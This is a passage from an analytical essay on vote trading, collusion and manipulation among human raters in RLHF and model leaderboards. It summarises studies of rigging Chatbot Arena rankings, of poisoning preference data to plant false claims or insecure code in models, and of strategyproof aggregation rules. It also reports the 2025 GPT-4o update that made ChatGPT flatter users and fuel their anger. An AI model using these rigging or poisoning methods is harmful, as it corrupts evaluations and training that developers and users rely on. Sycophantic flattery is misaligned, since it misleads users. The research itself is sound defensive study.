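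Neither experiment tested collusion. The platform gave participants a group discussion before the vote and a transparent record afterwards, both of which colluders need. But each participant voted on only one proposal, among strangers, so they had no second issue to trade votes on and little reason to expect to meet again. The 2026 paper leaves protection against fake accounts to future work. It also suggests choosing panels at random and changing them over time, so that no clique can keep dominating the decisions.

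*Inclusive.AI*, the grant report by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, notes that quadratic voting creates an incentive for a black market in votes that is very hard to suppress. It adds that language models could simulate the voters, which would let the organisers prevent trades. This would stop the simulated voters from exchanging messages, but it may not stop them from cooperating. In theory, according to the LessWrong post, two agents that can accurately predict each other's reasoning may be able to cooperate without communicating or checking afterwards what the other did. Copies of one language model might predict each other more accurately than people do, though nobody has shown that they would trade votes.

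A second phase, proposed in Gitcoin's *InclusiveAI* application, would have dealt with coordination more directly by using plural quadratic voting, which discounts correlated votes. The team included Joel Miller, who helped invent the discount that Gitcoin uses. Both published experiments used ordinary quadratic voting. In January 2024, OpenAI announced that it would form a team to build public input into the behaviour of its models.

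### Manipulation or ordinary politics

Readers of the LessWrong post disagreed about whether trading votes is wrong. One asked whether "collusion" was just another word for political organising, and gave the example of the Teamsters, an American trade union that allied with the civil rights movement in the 1960s. On this view, groups that help each other win are a normal part of democracy, and a voting rule is better if it encourages them to cooperate.

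Another participant replied that quadratic voting is meant to measure how much people care, and that spreading votes among friends to avoid the rising price spoils the measurement. A society that wants coalitions, on this view, can provide for them elsewhere. Another objection was that coalitions reward the ability to organise, which has little to do with how many people want something or how badly. In one commenter's example, three people prefer fruit to vegetables but can't coordinate because they have no common language, while two vegetable lovers can. If everyone has a single vote and the option with the most votes wins, the two get their way. Under quadratic voting, coordination gives them more influence, but fruit still wins.

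Economists haven't settled whether vote trading helps or harms voters overall. Casella and Macé find it typically inefficient, but its effect can depend on how the trades are made. Casella, Palfrey and Turban studied votes bought with money, comparing deals between the leaders of two groups with anonymous trading on an open market. They predicted that when leaders made the deals, the minority would win less often than it should, but the results would be better than with no trading. On the open market, the minority would win too often, and trading could leave voters as a whole worse off. Laboratory experiments supported both predictions.

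In the example of the 100 raters, whether a trade does more good than harm depends on how much the blocs care. Among the sixty outsiders, 42 lose and 18 gain if the A bloc's answer wins. If each of them has a stake of 1, their net loss is 24. The bloc's twenty members together gain more than that only if each has a stake above 1.2. A trade would therefore correct a mistake of majority voting if the blocs care a great deal, but create one if they care only slightly. Since indifferent raters lose nothing by keeping their promises, both kinds of bloc have a reason to trade, and the labels look the same in either case.

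OpenAI's grant teams ran into the problem that makes such trades attractive. In one project, every session included a few people who felt strongly that AI assistants should not refuse certain questions, and majority voting always left them with a result they strongly opposed. That team sought policies with support across political divides instead of leaving minorities to find allies. All the guidelines it produced with American participants, including those on vaccine information, had more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.

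Another idea is to have the voting rule arrange the trades itself, so that people can benefit without finding a trustworthy ally. But this gives voters a new reason to lie, as *quadratic voting with automatic collusion* discusses. Suppose you and a stranger have 100 credits each. The stranger wants puppies, you want frogs, and the rule adds your votes together and has you both spend all your credits in the combined direction. If you both vote honestly, puppies and frogs get 14.1 votes each. But if you cast 9.9 votes against puppies and only 1.4 for frogs, you cancel nearly all of the stranger's support for puppies. The combined direction is then almost entirely towards frogs, which get about 20 votes while puppies get 1.4.

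Whether coalitions among raters are defensible depends largely on what the developer has asked the raters to report. Conitzer and colleagues note that RLHF methods assume people's choices reflect a true reward function, with some noise. They also point out that developers often ask which response best meets a criterion, such as being helpful or unbiased. A rater who marks a false medical answer as the more accurate one in return for a favour is giving false evidence, and the comparison with the Teamsters doesn't excuse her. The case for coalitions is much stronger when a developer asks people what they want, as Inclusive.AI did with the images of nurses and CEOs. Even then, the users who must live with the result can't see a secret trade among hired raters or vote against it, as people normally can with a political coalition.

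## How far a few people can move pooled preference data

In the 100-rater example, a trade could reverse a result only if each bloc made up at least 15 per cent of the pool. Several research teams have studied whether smaller groups can change the outcome, either by adding misleading votes to real records from Chatbot Arena or by mixing malicious labels into the training data of small language models. Each simulated attacker pursues a single goal, so the experiments measure a minority's influence but not how well its members could trade.

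### Raising a model on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena hides the names of the two models in a comparison until the user has voted. Someone who wants to promote one model therefore has to wait for it to appear and recognise its answers.

Recognising a chosen model's answers is easier than changing its rank. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a team from Google, UC Berkeley and other institutions showed that an outsider could identify the model's answers with over 95 per cent accuracy. Starting from about 1.7 million real votes, the team then simulated an attacker who votes whenever the chosen model appears and otherwise abstains. Moving a model up or down one place took between 126 and 259 votes for the five lowest-ranked models, and between 163 and 3,125 for the top five.

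Waiting for a particular model to appear takes far more battles than voting on it, because any one of the 129 models in the pool appears in only about one battle in 65. Counting the battles in which the attacker abstained, moving a model one place in the ranking took 9,000 to 16,000 attempts near the bottom and 10,000 to 196,000 near the top.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who also votes in battles where the favoured model doesn't appear, choosing whichever result helps that model most. The table shows the average gain for six models that started around 92nd place. Its vote counts include battles in which the attacker abstained.

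| New votes | Places gained by voting only when the model appears | Places gained by voting in every battle |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

According to the paper's abstract, raising a model's rank takes hundreds of votes. The smallest batch in the paper's tables is 5,000 votes, which works out at 1,000 per place gained, so hundreds may be enough to pass a close rival but not to climb far. Another 22 models, including most of the leaders, rose by only two places on average, compared with one under the simpler method. This may be partly because leading models tend to have more votes already, which makes their scores harder to move.

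The table also assumes that the attacker always knows which models are answering. Min and colleagues ran a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 real votes, in which the attacker had to guess. An attacker with access to past votes gained about five places, and one who knew only the published scores gained about three. The simpler method gained about two.

### How a vote moves a model that isn't in the battle

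A Bradley–Terry fit estimates all the scores together, so a result between two models can change the rank of a third. Suppose model T has met only model B, and each has won 50 of their 100 battles, so the fit gives them equal scores. Model A has also met only B and has won 55 of 100 battles, which puts A's score 0.20 above the other two. If someone adds 11 votes for B over A, A has won 55 of 111 battles, just under half, and its score falls slightly below B's. T's score still equals B's, so T now ranks above A without having taken part in a new battle.

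On the real leaderboard, T's score rests on many direct battles with other models, so each outside vote moves it much less. Min and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the favoured model appeared in none of the new battles, and it still rose five or six places. Even 100,000 honest votes cast at the same time reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place.

A rater who cares only about topic A can benefit from her labels on topic B only by trading them with another rater. On a leaderboard, every vote feeds one ranking, so she can use all her votes for her own purposes and has less need of a partner.

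### Rankings that depend on a handful of votes

A few votes can decide which model leads a leaderboard, even when nobody is attacking it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough. In both, one version of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Removing these votes moved that version from second place to first.

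Upsets carry extra weight because the best fit makes each model's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. If a model has a 95 per cent chance of beating a weak opponent and loses, it falls 0.95 of a win short of the prediction, compared with half a win if it loses to an equal.

The result depends on choosing which votes to remove with hindsight, in a ranking whose top two models were almost tied, so it doesn't mean that any two voters could have chosen the winner. A fragile first place isn't evidence of bad voters either, since removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games was enough to change the top team in a similar ranking. First place was much harder to change in MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes. They attribute this to the questions and the experts, though MT-bench also ranked only six models,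 which makes near-ties less likely.

Huang and colleagues point out that developers fit reward models with the same formula, but their own tests covered only rankings. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) extends this work by examining both how few changes would alter a ranking and whether someone could choose those changes to produce a particular result.

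### Defences at the Arena

Min and colleagues tested three defences. The first temporarily ignores accounts that repeat the same choice many times in a row, and it cut the gain of an attacker who usually abstains by 80 per cent. The second, a statistical test for unusual voting patterns, caught some attackers, but one who mixed in ordinary votes mostly escaped detection and kept most of the gain. The third discards new votes that strongly contradict the existing scores. At its strictest setting, an attacker who voted in every battle still gained six or seven places, down from about ten.

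That last filter would also harm honest voting considerably. At the strictest setting, if the existing scores give model A a 75 per cent chance of beating model B, the filter throws out every new win for B. That removes a quarter of the honest votes between the two if the scores are right, and it prevents new votes from correcting the scores if B is actually the better model.

Defences can also work by making an attack more expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that the whole attack would cost about $440 without defences. If the site limited each account to 100 actions, an attack needing 10,000 actions would require 100 accounts. Making users write a new question each time would add about $2.20 per action, or $22,000 for the same attack. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 206,000 actions in the simulation, which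 would cost about $450,000 at that rate. But a well-funded attacker could hire many real users, whom these checks would not detect, as Gitcoin's identity checks also failed to do.

The Arena's operators worked with the Google and Berkeley team on these measures. The operators already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users, and they were adding logins and CAPTCHAs. In early 2025 they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard, although they might have missed a successful one.

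The platform has since grown and is now called Arena. LMArena (2025) reported over 3 million votes on more than 400 models by May 2025. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dates from April 2026. It focuses on openness and contains no rules on fraudulent votes. Arena has published its ranking code and part of its data, and has kept a public log of changes to its methods since July 2025. This lets outsiders audit the rankings, but published votes can also help attackers, as the realistic test by Min and colleagues showed.

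New models are the easiest targets because they have few votes. Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and it may show new models to users more often. Suppose a model has won half of 1,000 battles against opponents of equal strength. Another 50 wins would raise its score by about 17 points, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. After 20,000 battles with the same win rate, those 50 wins would add less than one point.

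Developers can also gain an advantage without false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that some companies could choose which scores to publish. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest measured score would exceed their true score by about two standard errors on average. Arena still lets developers test several variants privately, but it now marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

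### Malicious labels in training

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied whether malicious feedback can change a model itself, not just its place on a leaderboard. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 examples, 200 of which were malicious. In most tests they used KTO, which trains a language model directly on thumbs up and thumbs down. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train the model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

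The results depend heavily on what the attacker can do. An attacker with direct access to the data can write both the questions and the responses. An ordinary user can only ask questions and rate the model's responses.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, later tested DPO with direct access. In 10 per cent of their preference pairs, the preferred response expressed a negative attitude to AI that the user hadn't asked for. The table shows how often the trained models did what the attacker wanted.

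| Study and method | What the labels promoted | Attacker's access | Multiple-choice questions | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillel, KTO | False claims | Direct | 97% | 93% |
| Hillel, KTO | A made-up animal | Ordinary user | 51–65% | Mostly failed |
| Hillel, KTO | False financial news | Ordinary user | 81% | Mostly failed |
| Hillel, KTO | Insecure computer code | Ordinary user | 53% | 60% |
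| Hillel, DPO | A made-up animal | Ordinary user | 11% | 5% |
| Wu, DPO | Hostility to AI | Direct | Not tested | 30% and 7% |

The multiple-choice results are less alarming than they look, because each question had only two options and a model choosing at random would score 50 per cent. The malicious labels clearly had an effect, raising the rate at which the model chose the claim about the made-up animal from 5 to 51 per cent, but this only made the model unsure. For the financial news, the rate was already 34 per cent before training.

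When the model answered freely, which is closer to how people use a chatbot, an ordinary user succeeded only with the insecure code. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to make it contradict facts it has learned. The model's general abilities hardly changed in any of these tests, so a developer who checked only these abilities would have missed the attack.

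Hillel and colleagues describe the effects under DPO as comparable to those under KTO, but their figures for DPO are far lower. Wu and colleagues also found that DPO limits the damage, even when the attacker supplies the data. The 30 per cent in the table is for a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the 7 per cent is for one with 7 billion. Both models were at 1 per cent before training. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gap between the models may be partly due to chance.

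Both models had nonetheless learned the malicious preference. After training, they gave the malicious response a higher probability than the alternative in about 99 per cent of the malicious training pairs. Wu and colleagues suggest that the preference failed to carry over fully because DPO rewards a model for making the preferred response more likely relative to the other, not for producing it. Suppose a model would write the malicious response once in a million attempts and the ordinary one twice. If training makes the ordinary response a hundred times rarer and doesn't change the malicious one, the malicious response becomes fifty times as likely as the ordinary one, but the model still writes it only once in a million attempts.

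### Whether the number or the share of bad labels matters

Hillel and colleagues found that a large pool of preference data dilutes a few bad labels less than one might expect. When they combined 100 malicious examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time. They conclude that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of malicious examples, and cite work by Souly and colleagues that reached the same conclusion about poisoned training data more generally. They attribute this to the malicious examples all training the model towards the same behaviour, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and does little to counteract them.

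This explanation also implies that a small group has little effect on a question that many honest people label. In a Bradley–Terry fit, adding 100 false labels to 10,000 evenly divided honest labels on one comparison moves the score gap by only 0.02. With 20 honest labels instead of 10,000, the same 100 would move it by 2.4. A group's influence therefore depends on its share of the labels on that question, and on an obscure question a small group can easily be the majority. Users who choose their own topics can concentrate their labels this way, while paid raters rarely can.

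A large number of malicious examples doesn't guarantee success either. Even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were malicious, the model's free answers mostly left out the made-up animal and the false news. When 5,000 of 10,000 were malicious, the attack succeeded 16 per cent of the time.

Variety also seems to matter. In other experiments, Wu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. On one task, 100 different malicious examples among 10,000 produced the behaviour the attacker wanted at least 99 per cent of the time. When they instead repeated or reworded each of 50 malicious examples up to four times, the success rate stayed below 8 per cent, even though there were about twice as many malicious examples in total. They suggest that the repeated examples may have covered too narrow a range of content. A group of people who each write in their own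 way might therefore achieve more than one person who submits the same thing from many accounts.

### A shift without collusion

User feedback has already helped change a widely used model in a way its developer didn't want, without any sign of an attack. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

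OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Users sometimes prefer agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from the thumbs signal alone.

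A larger pool averages out individual mistakes but not a leaning that its members share. If users pick the more flattering of two answers 52 per cent of the time, a Bradley–Terry fit scores that answer 0.08 higher, whether there are a thousand labels or a billion.

Testing the update on a small group of users didn't reveal the problem either. They seemed to like it, and OpenAI's other tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. The episode shows that users' labels can affect a deployed model, but not that a few users could have produced the same change. That would depend on how much weight OpenAI gave the labels and how many honest users rated the same kinds of conversation.

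### A ring instead of a single attacker

None of these experiments included independent people with different aims who agree to support each other. Such a deal could be effective on a leaderboard. Suppose three people each want to promote a different model, and each takes part in 20,000 battles. If they vote for one another's models as well as their own, each model receives about as many votes as a lone attacker could give it in 60,000 battles. In the simulation by Min and colleagues, voting only for the favoured model raised it five places after 20,000 battles and 13 after 50,000. A ring of three might therefore raise each member's model by more than the ten places that a lone attacker gained by voting in every battle.

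Keeping the promise would also take little extra work. Each member already has to go through the 20,000 battles to promote her own model, and she would only need to vote in about 600 more of them. But her partners' models must not be close rivals of her own, or their gains could push hers down. Gitcoin's project owners had a similar reason to prefer partners in other categories. A member would also cast biased votes in about three times as many battles as someone who promoted only one model, which would give a test for unusual voting more evidence.

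In training, users who choose their own topics get no more labels by trading than by working alone. They might still gain from the variety their partners bring, but nobody has tested whether that variety is worth the trouble of finding partners.

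## Aggregation rules for raters who act strategically

Chatbot Arena's defences are meant to detect false votes or make them harder to cast. A developer could instead combine preference labels using a rule that gives raters nothing to gain from false ones. A rule is strategyproof if no single participant can gain by misreporting, and group-strategyproof if no group can gain by misreporting together. Researchers have designed an approximately strategyproof rule for RLHF, but that guarantee doesn't cover reciprocal backing, which takes at least two people. Nobody seems to have published a group-strategyproof rule for RLHF.

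### How one rater gains by exaggerating

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who care about different features of a model's responses. Each rater gives every feature a weight, and the value of a response to her is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. One existing method estimates each rater's weights from her labels and chooses the response with the highest total value across all raters.

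Their smallest example has two raters and two features, which we can call detail and politeness. The first rater cares only about detail, so her weights are (1, 0). The second cares only about politeness, with weights (0, 1). The model can give a response with features (½, ½) or a blunter, more detailed one with features (¾, 0).

| | Polite response (½, ½) | Blunt response (¾, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the first rater, true weights (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
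| Value to the second rater, true weights (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value the first rater reports, with weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after her false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the polite response wins and the first rater gets 0.5. If she labels as though politeness annoyed her, the blunt response wins and she gets 0.75, but the second rater gets nothing and the true total falls from 1 to 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie also works against a rule that maximises the value to the worst-off rater when the second rater cares equally about both features.

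A rater who lies about her preferences can harm the others much more than she gains. Suppose ten raters each put a weight of 0.1 on accuracy, and an eleventh cares only about a feature that barely varies. An accurate response is worth about 1 to the ten raters together. Another response is worth nothing to them and 0.01 to the eleventh, but it scores highly on a third feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh rater claims to put a weight of 1 on this third feature, the second response narrowly wins. She gains 0.01, and the others together lose about 1. The lie works because the ten raters have weak preferences and the method lets one person claim a weight as large as all of theirs combined.

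### The limit on strategyproof methods

Economists often use payments to encourage honest reports, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications and look for a rule that works without them. They first prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/N of the best achievable welfare. Here N is the number of raters and welfare is the total value to all of them, so with 100 raters the guarantee is at most 1 per cent.

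The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections. According to the theorem, a voting rule that always picks a single winner, and under which at least three options can win, can be strategyproof only if it always follows one particular voter. Any election can be turned into an RLHF problem by giving each response its own feature and choosing the raters' weights to match the voters' rankings. A strategyproof RLHF method would therefore also be a strategyproof voting rule, and would have to follow one rater or choose between only two responses.

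Both options can produce far less welfare than is possible. Suppose one of 100 raters has a favourite response that is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to anyone else. Another response is worth nearly 1 to her and 1 to each of the other 99. A method that always follows her produces welfare of about 1, when the other response would have produced nearly 100. A method limited to two responses produces no welfare if nobody values either of them.

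Choosing at random doesn't remove the limit. Suppose each of the 100 raters has a different favourite that only she values, but they all share a second choice that is almost as good. A method that follows a randomly chosen rater never picks the shared second choice, so it again achieves a total value of about 1 out of a possible 100.

These are worst cases, and a strategyproof method may do much better with a developer's actual raters. The proof also allows any ranking of three or more responses, so restricting the problem can make a better guarantee possible.

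### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour without affecting the others. Their method, the pessimistic median, has four steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each rater's labels to estimate her weights.
2. Work out the range of weights that is plausible given her labels. The range narrows as she labels more comparisons.
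3. Choose one plausible set of weights for every rater and take the median for each feature. Doing this for all possible choices gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each way the model could behave using the plausible median that makes it look worst, and choose the behaviour with the highest score.

With unlimited labels, the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. The model becomes as polite as possible if the median weight on politeness is positive, and as blunt as possible if it is negative. A rater who likes politeness gains nothing by exaggerating, because her weight is already positive, and pretending to dislike politeness can only hurt her.

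With limited labels, an estimate close to zero may have the wrong sign, which can give a rater a small incentive to misreport. The most she can gain by misreporting is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater labels. A hundred times as many labels would cut this bound to a tenth. The bound also depends on how well her comparisons cover all the ways the model might end up behaving, since a lie could push the model towards behaviour she has hardly been asked about.

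If raters are honest, the welfare loss has two parts. The first is proportional to √(d/N), where N is the number of raters, so it shrinks as raters join. The second is proportional to N√(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons each rater labels, so it grows with the number of raters unless each also labels more. To keep the second part constant while doubling the number of raters, each rater must label four times as many comparisons, so the developer needs eight times as many labels in total.

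The assumptions are strong. The developer must know the relevant features, each rater's values must be a weighted sum of them, and the features must be separately adjustable. The last assumption fails even in the two-rater example, where the only way to get more detail is to give up politeness.

Another problem with the welfare guarantee is that its proof assumes the median weight approaches the average as more raters join. This is true if opinions are spread symmetrically, but not if they are skewed. Suppose 60 per cent of raters put a weight of −1 on a feature and 40 per cent put +3 on it. The average is +0.6, so the feature does more good than harm, but the median stays at −1 however many raters there are.

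### Medians and means against a bloc

A median limits what one rater can do, but a bloc can move it a long way. Suppose raters say how much of some feature they want on a scale from 0 to 100, and everyone in a bloc that makes up a share q of the raters answers 100. Half of all raters must still be below the median, and they all come from outside the bloc, so the median moves to the 0.5/(1 − q) quantile of the other raters' answers. For q = 20 per cent, this is their 62.5th percentile. A bloc with more than half the raters controls the result.

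How far the result moves depends on how the other raters' answers are spread. The table compares answers spread evenly across the scale with answers clustered around 50 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Bloc's share | Percentile of the other raters | Median, answers spread evenly | Median, answers clustered | Mean, either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5th | 50.5 | 50.1 | 50.5 |
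| 10% | 55.6th | 55.6 | 51.4 | 55 |
| 20% | 62.5th | 62.5 | 53.2 | 60 |
| 40% | 83.3rd | 83.3 | 59.7 | 70 |
| 49% | 98th | 98 | 70.6 | 74.5 |

The median resists the bloc much better than the mean when most people roughly agree. When answers are spread evenly, a large bloc moves the median further than the mean. This comparison depends on the scale having a maximum. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) points out that without one, a single person can move an average anywhere. If 99 raters average 50 and the last one wants the result to be 60, she can answer 1,050.

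The bloc moves the median through its size, and its members don't have to lie. Members who want 70 have the same effect as members who want 100, as long as the median is below 70. On a single scale, the median is group-strategyproof. But a bloc can gain by recruiting partners who would otherwise have answered like everyone else. If two blocs, each with 20 per cent of the raters, support each other's issues, the result on each issue moves from the 62.5th percentile of the remaining raters to the 83rd.

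Optimism, the blockchain project whose quadratic voting Yu and colleagues studied, used the mean in its second funding round and versions of the median in the third and fourth. Yu and colleagues found that both are vulnerable if the organisers exclude blank votes. Suppose ten voters give a project an average of 100 tokens and everyone else leaves it blank. If five opponents enter almost nothing instead of leaving it blank, the mean falls to 67. The median can fall further than the mean. If four votes are 0 and four are 100, both are 50, but one more vote of 0 lowers the mean to 44 and the median to 0.

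Counting blanks as zeros solves the problem for the mean but not for the median. Most voters leave most projects blank, so the median for nearly every project would be zero. RLHF has a similar difficulty with features that few raters care about. If the developer leaves out raters who are indifferent to a feature, those raters can change its median by pretending to have an opinion. If the developer counts them as zeros, the median may be zero even though the feature matters a great deal to a minority.

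Yu and colleagues also simulated attacks in which colluding projects coordinated their supporters. The manipulation scores were above 9,000 for both the mean and the median, and well below 1 for quadratic voting. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the formulas for the attacks on the mean and median reduce every vote outside the colluding group to almost zero, while in the attack on quadratic voting the other voters keep their votes.

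### Two raters who trade

The guarantee for the pessimistic median assumes that one rater changes her labels while everyone else's stay fixed, but in a vote trade two people change their labels at once. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo decide issues X and Y separately by majority. Ana strongly wants X and mildly opposes Y, Ben strongly wants Y and mildly opposes X, and Cleo opposes both. The table shows what each person gains or loses compared with neither issue passing.

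| | X passes | Y passes | Both pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Ben | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Cleo, if she opposes both mildly | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Cleo, if she opposes both strongly | −3 | −3 | −6 |

If everyone votes honestly, each issue fails by two votes to one. If Ana and Ben agree to support each other, both issues pass and each of them gains 2. Total welfare then rises by 2 if Cleo's opposition is mild and falls by 2 if it is strong. The trade lowers total welfare if Cleo loses more than 4 in total, but Ana and Ben have the same reason to make it either way.

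The pessimistic median would give the same results if X and Y were features of a model's behaviour and these numbers were the raters' weights. When the raters are honest, the median weight on each feature is negative, so the model avoids both. If Ana and Ben each label as though they liked both features, the medians become positive. Averaging the honest weights would have given the better result in both cases, adopting X and Y when Cleo's opposition was mild and rejecting them when it was strong. But averaging gives each rater an incentive to exaggerate.

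Strategyproofness does make the deal harder to sustain. Ana is better off voting honestly against Y whatever Ben does, so if Ben keeps his promise, she can get 3 by breaking hers. By the same reasoning as for project owners, the deal can last through a series of similar votes only if the discount factor is at least one third.

The majority's preferences form a cycle here. Two of the three people prefer passing both issues to passing neither, two prefer passing neither to passing only X, and two prefer passing only X to passing both. Economists once hoped that vote trading would lead groups out of such cycles to a good compromise. Casella and Macé describe a well-known counterexample by William Riker and Steven Brams, in which three voters decide six proposals. Without trading, all six pass and each voter ends up with 2. Each pair of voters then makes a trade in which both gain 2 and the third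 voter loses 6. After the three trades, every proposal fails and everyone has 0.

Other kinds of median don't solve the problem. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that taking the median of each coordinate separately is strategyproof but not group-strategyproof. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location in two dimensions* (2020) collects results for people who are choosing a point on a plane and each want it as close as possible to their own ideal. According to these results, the only strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike and never pick a point when another would suit everyone better are coordinate-by-coordinate medians. With three people, any two can outvote the third on both coordinates, so they can move the result closer to both their ideals unless it already lies on the line between them.

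The geometric median treats all the features together and picks the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's reported points. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe it as the point where the raters' pulls balance if everyone pulls with equal force. A colluding minority can't move it arbitrarily far, but a single person can sometimes gain a lot by misreporting. With many raters, the possible gain depends on how unevenly opinions are spread across the features. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that people may exaggerate their views on the most polarised issue, making it look more polarised and giving others more reason to exaggerate. The geometric median wouldn't stop Ana and Ben either, since if two out of three people report the same point, that point is always the result.

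A method that always followed the same rater would ignore everyone else, but it would be group-strategyproof, because no group could offer that rater anything better than her own choice. In their 2026 survey, An and Du list incentive guarantees and resistance to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

### Voting on one question at a time

Pooled RLHF may already be strategyproof under some conditions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that chooses between two responses to each question. The raters' values are again weighted sums of known features. The paper proves that a method is strategyproof if it decides each question by a vote in which more support for a response never makes that response less likely to be chosen.

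Ordinary pooled training comes close to such a method if raters always pick the response they prefer and the training questions match those the model will face. On average, the trained model then affects people as though it answered each question by following the choice of a randomly picked rater, so a rater who gives a false label only makes the response she dislikes more likely.

This result is compatible with Kleine Buening and colleagues' finding that existing methods are open to manipulation, because the two papers study different systems. Kleine Buening and colleagues examined methods that estimate how strongly each rater feels, which gives raters a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues count only which response each rater picks. Their questions also have just two possible responses, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to any single question.

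Ana and Ben can still gain by trading. If the model follows a random rater on each issue, X and Y each have a one-in-three chance of passing when everyone is honest, and Ana's expected gain is 0.67. If they trade, each chance rises to two in three and her expected gain rises to 1.33. Every label changes the odds slightly, as it does in a Bradley–Terry fit, so even two raters among thousands would gain a little by trading.

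Following a random rater can also waste almost all the achievable welfare when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't find this pattern in real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, language model responses or dilemmas for self-driving cars, and the loss was limited in all four cases.

Some of the 2,387 people who had compared language model responses would still have been better off with a model that chose at random. This was true under pooled training, the random-rater rule and even the model that maximised total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a minimum level of welfare for each person, which could protect someone in Cleo's position. But the developer would have to calculate that level from people's own reports, and the proof of strategyproofness doesn't extend to this rule.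 Cleo could exaggerate her losses to block a trade that did more good than harm.

### A limit on what a group can gain

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a guarantee against groups of raters. They note that if 50.1 per cent of raters prefer one of two responses, training that simply maximises the reward makes the model give that response every time. A tiny group can then switch which response the model always gives. They want the model to give each response roughly in proportion to the share of raters who like it best.

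Pairwise labels set an upper limit on how many people like each response best, though they don't give the exact number. If only 40 per cent of raters prefer red to blue, no more than 40 per cent can have red as their favourite. The method finds the lowest share of raters each response wins against any rival, and makes the model give the responses in proportion to those shares.

In the earlier example of five people and three colours, two put red first and three put blue first. Red's worst result is 40 per cent, against blue. Blue's worst result is 60 per cent, and green's is zero because everyone prefers red to it. The model would therefore answer blue 60 per cent of the time and red 40 per cent, the same as their shares of first choices.

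Kim and colleagues prove that if a share w of the raters have the same favourite response, they can't make the model give it more than (w + 1)/2 of the time, however they misreport. For a group of 20 per cent, the limit is 60 per cent. The limit is often much lower. For example, it is 27 per cent if the group's favourite gets 30 per cent support against its strongest rival.

In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, a group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6 percentage points under standard RLHF, but by less than 0.1 points under one version of the new rule. This protection involves a trade-off, because people preferred the fully proportional version's choice to a random film 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for RLHF's choice.

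The guarantee covers a group whose members share a favourite, while everyone else's labels stay the same. It doesn't apply to a ring, whose members want different things and help each other get them. A proportional rule does still reduce what a ring can win. In the earlier example with 100 raters, a trade between two blocs turned a losing answer into a winning one. Under a proportional rule, the same trade would make the model give that answer 58 per cent of the time instead of 48.

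### Duplicate responses and duplicate raters

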